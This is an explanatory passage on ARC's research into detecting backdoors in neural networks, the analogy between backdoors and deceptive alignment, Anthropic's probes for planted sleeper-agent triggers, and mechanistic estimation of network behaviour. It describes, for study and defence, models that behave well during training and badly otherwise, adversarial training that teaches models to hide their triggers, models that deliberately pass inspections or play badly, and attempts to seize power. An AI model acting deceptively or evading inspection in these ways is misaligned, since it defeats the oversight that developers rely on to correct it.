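Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer. Simple mechanistic defences can fail on other classes of functions. For example, a defence that looks for logic gates receiving an unusual combination of inputs would miss a formula that Thomas Read found. The formula differs from the original on a single input, yet every gate receives each combination at least an eighth of the time.

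Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express about as much as neural networks. The proof uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. If two programs have the same size and behave identically, no efficient observer can tell from an indistinguishability obfuscator's output which of them it rewrote.

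In the proof, the original function is an obfuscated program whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored function gives the opposite answer on the trigger and matches the original everywhere else. Its code contains only a reduced key, which works for every input except the trigger, and a stored answer for the trigger. Without the full key, an efficient defender can't tell whether the stored answer is the right one, and the obfuscation hides that the program handles the trigger separately. A defender with unlimited time would win almost every game by learning and voting, so the difficulty is purely computational.

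Efficient defence is thus possible for more classes of functions than efficient learning is, but not for the class of all circuits. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether it is possible for some important classes, including circuits with few layers relative to their size.

### An attacker who can only supply labels

In this game, the attacker can write any function in the class directly into the model. Many real attackers can only slip poisoned examples into the training data, and the model must then learn the function through training. In the preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that this restriction removes the attacker's cryptographic advantage. If training installs a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. A rule that no efficient procedure can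 learn can't be installed this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85–93% accuracy. In the other version, the trigger depended on the remainder when a weighted sum of all 16 numbers was divided by 1,024, and the weights were random and secret. Attacker and defender both stayed at about 50%. The attacker's models reached 82–87% on their training examples because they had partly memorised them, but they hadn't learned the rule. Gradient descent fails here for the same reason as on parity, since the rules for different secret weights are almost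 uncorrelated.

The theorem assumes that the poisoned examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is judged, and that the defender has labelled examples of triggers. These labelled examples can be hard to get. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of up to ten chosen strings appearing in the same text, and the defender used an existing method to guess likely triggers from the model. The guesses gave good enough labels for up to eight strings, although this required some extra data. Most runs with ten strings failed.

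### Can training play the attacker?

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it detects signs that it is in training and badly when those signs are missing. In this analogy, $f$ is a model that behaves well everywhere, $f^*$ is the deceptive model, and the trigger is an input on which $f^*$ misbehaves. No person inserts the deceptive behavior, so ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes the analogy as "modeling the training process as an adversary".

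Part of the analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment doesn't depend on hidden intentions. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) points out that current training methods optimise average behaviour and give no good worst-case guarantees, so a model can still behave badly on rare inputs even if nobody planted a backdoor. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 weaknesses in 56 normally trained models from the Internet, which an attacker could exploit like planted backdoors. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. This is good evidence that ordinary training produces trigger-like inputs, but not that it hides them from every efficient inspector, because a more general search did find them.

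The best argument against treating training as an adversary is that training doesn't reward obfuscation. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so a readable network and an obfuscated one that compute the same function have the same loss. Obfuscation also takes extra machinery, which training would have to build without lowering the loss. ARC agrees that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the construction in the theorem about circuits. In Kaneko's experiment with secret weights, training couldn't find even a small function of a similar kind from its labels, which supports this view.

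But a network can be hard to understand even if no one has hidden anything in it. ARC notes that most trained networks are already, in an informal sense, largely obfuscated to the people who study them, and considers this a potential problem for detecting deception. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC asks whether a computation could give the same answer for two different reasons that no efficient method can tell apart. Its closest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number $n$ passes if $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder after division by $n$, for randomly chosen $a$. Every prime passes, but so does 561 (3 × 11 × 17), because of a coincidence among its factors. Better tests can tell these cases apart, but mathematicians used the Fermat test for a long time before they had any. ARC knew of no example that still lacked an efficient way to distinguish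 the two reasons, but it gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and strong enough for its purposes.

The contrary argument is that developers don't keep whatever model training produces. A later overview by one ARC researcher describes a model's parameters as heavily optimised to look good to us, "and quite possibly to fool us". Suppose one candidate model in 100 is deceptive and an inspection catches 90% of those. Rejecting the ones it catches lowers the share to about one in 1,000. But the inspection misses all the deceptive models that remain, so repeating it won't help. Training directly on the inspection result is riskier, because each step moves the weights towards a better result, and hiding the problem may improve the result as much as removing it would. A model that knew about the inspection could also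 deliberately try to pass it.

Experiments with planted backdoors give some support to both sides. In 2024, Anthropic tested language models that it had trained to misbehave when a prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers recorded a model's internal activations for a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and took the difference. They then scored prompts along this single direction, and a randomly chosen prompt that would trigger bad behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one over 99% of the time. The method found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

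A trigger can therefore be easy to detect from a model's internals even when its outputs look normal. But nobody had trained these models to hide the trigger from such a test, and Anthropic warns that the signal may be a by-product of how it planted the backdoors. In related experiments, adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour, sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead of removing the backdoor. That fits the worry about selection, but it shows only that training can preserve and conceal a backdoor somebody planted. None of these experiments tested a model that had become deceptive on its own, and Anthropic left open whether its method would work on one.

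Defences based on learning and voting probably won't be enough for models that might be deceptive. ARC argues that a trigger for deceptive behaviour wouldn't be random, since it would depend on the model's reasoning about its situation. It also argues that a new model trained on the old one's answers could become deceptive for the same reasons. Kaneko's defence doesn't help either, because it needs labelled examples of the trigger, which nobody would have.

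Defenders can watch the whole training process, an advantage that the game leaves out. In the proof about circuits, anyone with the full secret key can compute the right answer for the trigger and see that the backdoored function gives the wrong one. ARC hopes that records of training could play the same role as the key. According to the later overview, any check that must withstand an adversary needs such monitoring. This is partly why the same researchers work on explaining networks. ARC has also proposed versions of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computation, to find out whether that makes efficient defence possible.

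## The search for an explanation of every network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit whose researchers devised the backdoor game, wants a method that can explain every neural network, including the worst ones an adversary could choose. An explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as a program can use it to answer questions about what the network does.

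ARC's main question is how often a model would do something catastrophic. The usual way to estimate this is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes, which fails when they are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. It happens on one input in $10^{18}$, so finding it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew that the failures were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

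ARC could try to explain only the networks that training tends to produce, but a wrong guess about which networks those are might exclude the dangerous ones. ARC therefore avoids convenient assumptions, such as that networks store their features linearly. It also hopes that a method that does at least as well as sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. ARC conjectures that explanation is possible even in the worst case, although theorists usually use worst cases to prove that something is impossible.

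### Outrageous coincidences

ARC's optimism comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that seemingly outrageous coincidences in mathematics have reasons. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are 3s. But if 11% were, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. They see no hint of one, so they believe the share isn't 11%.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Let $C$ be such a circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. The property $P(C)$ holds if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

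A circuit is very unlikely to have this property by chance. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random function, each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For $n = 10$, we would expect about a thousand of the roughly one million inputs to give such an output, and the chance that none do is about $10^{-445}$. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns the zeros at the end into ones.

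ARC conjectures that a polynomial-time verifier $V$ exists, which receives a circuit $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, such that

- for every $C$ with the property $P(C)$, some $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V$ accept, and
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

The advice is supposed to point out the structure that gives the circuit its property. ARC dropped an earlier version in which the property was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier could have checked that well enough by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation.

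The 99% is essential because a 100% version would imply NP = coNP. In that version, $V$ would never accept a circuit that lacks the property $P$, so any advice it accepted would be a short proof that the circuit has the property. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those for which every "no" has one. Whether a circuit has $P$ is a question in coNP, because a single input that breaks the property proves the "no".

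It is also as hard as any question in coNP. Take any circuit $D$ with $n$ inputs and one output, and build

$$C'(x, y, z) = \begin{cases} (x, y, z) & \text{if } D(x) = 1 \\ (x, y, \bar z) & \text{if } D(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $x$, $y$ and $z$ have $n$ bits each and $\bar z$ is $z$ with every bit flipped. If $z$ is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly when $D(x) = 1$. So $P(C')$ holds exactly when $D$ never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote has this the wrong way round, but its conclusion is right.) Short proofs of $P$ would therefore give short proofs that a circuit never outputs 1, and through them short proofs for everything in coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that these exist.

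The weaker conjecture lets the verifier make mistakes, which are unavoidable for some circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ without any pattern. Only $2^n$ different cases then matter, and each has a $2^{-n}$ chance of violating the property, so about 37% of such circuits happen to have it. $V$ must accept all of these, but the only structure that advice can point out is that the first $n$ bits don't change. That is equally true of the circuits without the property, so $V$ will wrongly accept some of them too. The conjecture allows this because circuits of this kind make up far less than 1% of random circuits.

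Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, and ARC suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it. A refutation could lead ARC to change its research direction.

### Matching random sampling

A verifier only accepts or rejects, but to judge a model's risk we need a number. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows deductively from the structure of the network. Sampling instead infers the average from individual cases. Consider the small circuit

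$$(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_2 \wedge x_3)$$

in which each bit is 1 half the time. If we multiply probabilities gate by gate, each bracket is true with probability 1/4 and the whole circuit with probability 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both brackets use $x_2$. Both estimates are mechanistic, but the better one takes the shared bit into account.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its rough test is whether a method avoids random sampling. Suppose a crude argument gives an average output of 0, and evaluating a hundred of the $2^n$ possible inputs then gives 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should give $100/2^n$, because there is no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way.

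The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always keep up with sampling. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a random context that specifies which question we are asking. For every architecture $M$, there should be an estimator $G$ such that every $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, with which $G$ is mechanistic and satisfies the following for every $\varepsilon > 0$:

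$$\text{time of } G = O\!\left(\frac{\text{Time}(M_\theta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big]$$

These are the time and squared error of averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator is allowed about the time of 10,000 runs of the network and a squared error of at most a ten-thousandth of the output's variance. The principle would be trivial without the context $c$, because the explanation could contain the answer, whereas a random context usually leaves too many answers to write down.

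ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling, because some networks contain randomness that no explanation can remove. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but uses only ten of them, and its outputs for the 1,024 combinations of those ten follow no pattern. An explanation can show which 90 bits are irrelevant, but the estimator still has to try the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling.

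### An explainer with the same time as training

So far, the principle implies only that an explanation exists. That is little use if nobody can find it, and the worst-case results on obfuscated backdoors suggest that finding it is sometimes impossible.

A common reply to such results is that ordinary training wouldn't produce the bad network. ARC replies differently, with a "train and explain" version of the principle. It replaces "for every $\theta$" with "for every training algorithm $T$". $T$ turns a random seed $s$ into weights $T(s)$. For each $T$ there must be an explaining algorithm $E$, which turns the same seed into an explanation $E(s)$ and takes at most a constant factor longer than $T$. The error now also averages over seeds:

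$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\Big[\big(G(T(s), E(s), c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]\big]$$

$T$ can be SGD, with the seed supplying the starting weights and the order of the examples. It can also be an adversary who generates a secret key and hides it in the weights. $E$ has the same seed and enough time to repeat the adversary's steps, so it can put the key in the explanation. If the adversary spends longer looking for a worse network, $E$ gets more time too. If both have unlimited time, we get the original principle back, because $T$ can find the worst possible weights and $E$ can find the most helpful explanation.

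This handles worst cases without assuming that they are rare, but the explainer needs access to the training process, so it can't help someone who has only downloaded the finished network. It could also double the compute needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. And the estimator may have to accept the explanation without proof. For example, if $T$ tries many random networks and keeps one with an unusually high average output, $E$ can report this but may have no short way to prove it.

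ARC has no general recipe for $E$. One idea is to use a compressed description of the weights as the explanation, on the theory that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also make the weights compressible. ARC has since found a problem with this idea. A network might begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The function's output may then need compressing, and compressing the weights wouldn't help.

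### Networks with random weights

Networks with random weights need no explainer, because nothing has selected their weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), a paper on multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks), ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if ARC could update the explanation after each training step, it could explain trained networks too.

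Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked when a random network behaves like a random function. This matters because a property is an outrageous coincidence only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They found that this depends on the activation function $\sigma$. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, two uncorrelated inputs leave a layer with a correlation of

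$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]}$$

where $z$ follows a standard bell curve. For ReLU this is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, and the correlation rises to 0.49 after a second layer and 0.60 after a third. A deep ReLU network therefore treats all inputs more and more alike, which fits the finding that random ReLU networks tend to compute simple functions. If we subtract about 0.4 from the ReLU's output so that its average is zero, the correlation shrinks instead. An initial correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 and then to 0.36. The activation function tanh also has an average of zero, and Dunbar and Aaronson proved, using a standard approximation for wide networks, that outputs become nearly independent with depth exactly when a nonlinear activation has this property.

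They then proposed a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, and said they were agnostic about whether it is true. A network has their property if none of the $2^n$ inputs of +1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. As stated, this property doesn't seem rare enough. Each input has a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving such an output, so we would expect one on average, and if the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property by chance. The verifier would have to accept all of these, so it could not also reject 99% of random networks, as the conjecture requires. Looking at only half of the outputs would fix this, because about $2^{n/2}$ inputs would then break the property in a typical network.

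ARC has a stronger result on estimation. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a random network's average output without running it on any inputs. With one ReLU neuron, for instance, if the weighted sum follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples would typically miss this by about 0.006.

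The sums in a wide random network follow bell curves only approximately, so Wu and colleagues describe each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. Their algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs, approximates those of each layer in turn, and so estimates the network's average output. Tracking higher orders takes more computation but reduces the error in wide enough networks.

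For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, they proved that this achieves a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activations and requires $\varepsilon^2$ to shrink at least as fast as $1/n^2$. They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256:

| Hidden layers | Best versions of the algorithm compared with sampling |
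|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times less computation for the same error |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times less |
| 8 | worse than sampling when it tracks fourth-order cumulants |

Computation is measured in arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithm is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that its average output was the probability of exceeding a threshold. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, sampling can't usefully estimate probabilities far below 1 in 5,695, but the algorithm's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that.

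These are good results, but they depend on the weights being random. In a trained network, certain high-order cumulants can matter a great deal, and an algorithm that tracks only the low orders would miss them. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which was slightly less efficient than using SGD. They suggest this may be because their guarantees stop applying once training has changed the weights.

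ARC has also opened the problem to outsiders through a contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). Entrants receive the weights of a random network and must estimate its average outputs within a fixed budget of computation. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and those in the second have 16 layers of 1,024. In each phase, the budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. These networks are much deeper than the ones on which the algorithm did best, though Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error depends on the ratio of depth to width. In the second phase that ratio is the same as in their experiments with four layers. Submissions close on 17 October 2026. The contest may produce better algorithms for random networks,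 but it doesn't test them on trained networks.

### Explaining ten parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of very small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has studied one family the longest, recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. A network in this family updates a short list of hidden values $h$ with each number $x_t$ and then gives every position a score:

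$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh} h_n$$

The list starts at zero, and the position with the highest score is the answer. For ARC, explaining such a network means giving a good mechanistic estimate of its accuracy on random numbers.

The smallest network that ARC analysed in detail has two hidden values and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. These weights do it perfectly:

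$$W^{hi} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{hh} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{oh} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the numbers are 3 and 1. After the first step, the hidden values are (3, 0). The second step gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(-3+1,\ 3-1) = (0, 2)$, and the scores are (−2, 2), so the network correctly chooses the second position. In general, the scores are $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$.

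ARC worked out these weights by hand after studying the trained network, which matches them only approximately. The difference between the trained network's two scores has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with positive coefficients that vary between six regions of the plane. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the difference has the right sign. For instance, if $0 < x_0 < x_1$ and $a_0 < a_1$, the difference must be negative, which is correct. In the other two regions, the coefficients would have to be equal for perfect accuracy, and they are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$.

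The network is therefore wrong only in two thin slivers next to the line $x_0 = x_1$. Together they cover $1/(2\pi \times 2^{11})$ of the plane, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting, which adds up how unlikely each finding in an explanation was before anyone looked. A yes-or-no finding that was equally likely to go either way adds one bit, and a coincidence with a one in $2^{11}$ chance adds 11 bits.

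| Finding | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality in two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

If the network's accuracy is still surprising given the explanation, that adds bits to the total, but here the estimate is almost exact. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. That number is hard to measure, but ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches it, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to get such a low error rate.

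The test keeps a long list of checks from counting as an explanation. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so checking every region of a deeper network would take far more bits than the weights contain. Training can't have applied more selection than the weights can hold, so such a list would fail the test.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four hidden values and reads three numbers. Checking every region would already take too much computation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network, though it is less sure than in the first case.

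The third network has 16 hidden values and reads ten numbers, and ARC has not managed to explain it.

| Parameters | Numbers read | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | no |

ARC did find out what some of the 432-parameter network's neurons do. Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number arrived (or 0 if every number was negative), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, they behave approximately like this:

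| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Two more neurons, 1 and 6, use these values to compute the largest number with one recent position left out, minus the latest number. Such maxima help with the task because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten such maxima, but it needs 22 hidden values instead of 16.

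This accounts for only five of the 16 neurons, including neuron 7, which compares the maximum with the latest number. Most of the others are densely connected to one another. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those of its hand-built network, and knowing an algorithm that would solve the task doesn't explain why this network gets 95.3% of the sequences right. The approximations in ARC's analysis also get worse for the more complicated neurons. Most importantly, ARC couldn't use the analysis to produce an accuracy estimate competitive with sampling.

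Ordinary training produced this network for a task that takes one sentence to describe, and the network contains no secret key or puzzle. We therefore can't assume that a network is easy to explain just because it is small and came from training. ARC's standard for an explanation is demanding, though. By a looser standard, such as naming what some of the neurons do, the network is already partly understood. People have also studied it mostly by hand, without an explainer that follows the network through training, so their failure to meet ARC's standard doesn't show that no efficient explanation exists.

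ARC has challenged others to match sampling on this network. A good method should also work on copies of the network with noise added to the weights, because an estimate for a single network could be right by luck. At least one outside researcher has since posted a partial analysis of how the network encodes positions, but it didn't include an estimate of the network's accuracy. In August 2026, Paul Christiano, who had just returned to ARC as executive director, described explaining the AlgZoo networks as a huge milestone still ahead.

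A commenter on Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) claimed to have solved the 432-parameter network, reporting an accuracy computed from the weights that matched a sampled value to six digits. The code is private, so outsiders can't check the claim. The close match is a reason for caution, because a sampled accuracy is normally that precise only after about a hundred billion runs. More likely, both numbers came from the same runs, in which case the method sorted observed errors into categories and didn't predict them.

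### Facts that have no explanation

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, published a series of objections to its plans later that year. His main worry was what he called empirical regularities. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American politics, and nothing inside the model explains why. For the model, it is just a fact about the training data. An explanation of the model must be allowed to assume such facts. But if it may also assume that the model behaves nicely when asked to, it is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi didn't see how to separate the facts an explanation may assume from those it must explain.

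Matolcsi also doubted that an automated explainer would focus on the right things. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. An explainer searching for the best account of these facts might rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never used, and run out of time before it reached anything related to deception. He called this the problem of capacity allocation and considered it crucial. ARC planned at the time to design a measure of explanation quality that would reward the right priorities, but he saw no way to construct one.

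Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and to take facts for granted only when they concern data from an unknown source. For example, ARC once considered treating the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. It now thinks an explanation should predict how much a chess program's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen, and do so more accurately than playing out games with the same amount of computation.

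Such an explanation wouldn't contain the word "trying" or teach anyone chess. But if the program sometimes decided to play badly, the estimated chance of winning should fall in exactly those games. ARC hopes to detect attempts to seize power in a similar way, by estimating how likely an investigation of an incident would be to find something horribly wrong.

On capacity allocation, Christiano replied that the estimator can handle unimportant details by computing for longer, so the explanation needs to cover only the structure that training put into the network. He also argued that an explanation should assume the simplest facts that are enough to derive the model's behaviour. It might assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is simple, but it wouldn't assume that the model always behaves nicely, which is about as complicated as the model itself.

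This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised. It is also easier to test, because a chess program or a tiny recurrent network contains no facts about the outside world that could be blamed for a failed explanation. But it makes the first step harder, since ARC can no longer set aside a troublesome pattern as an empirical regularity. In any realistic application, models learn from real data and use outside tools such as search engines, so the explainer still has to decide which facts about the world to learn. Christiano thinks that predicting the model's training loss would show which ones matter, but ARC hasn't tested this. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use of the method could avoid choosing which facts to learn.

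### The odds of explaining what training finds

Christiano divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, and he considers this very likely. The second is that explaining something is not much harder than finding it, and he puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50".

His main evidence for the second bet is the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have usually been able to explain them the same way. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated patterns, and ARC hopes that it can also find the explanations if somebody sets up the search correctly. The analogy is encouraging but weak, because mathematicians choose which patterns to study and may favour those they have some hope of understanding, while gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss.

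AlgZoo is more direct evidence, and so far it counts against the bet. Training found the 432-parameter network automatically, but researchers haven't managed to explain it despite substantial effort. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the bet is about an automated explainer that runs alongside training, and ARC hasn't built one. But such an explainer would have to work on networks of this size before anyone could trust it on a language model with billions of parameters.

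Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi, who reported that people at ARC usually put the chance at 10–20%, thinks it is much lower. Christiano argues that the work is worth doing at those odds, because success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI and the plan is now specific enough for failure to be visible. If it fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.
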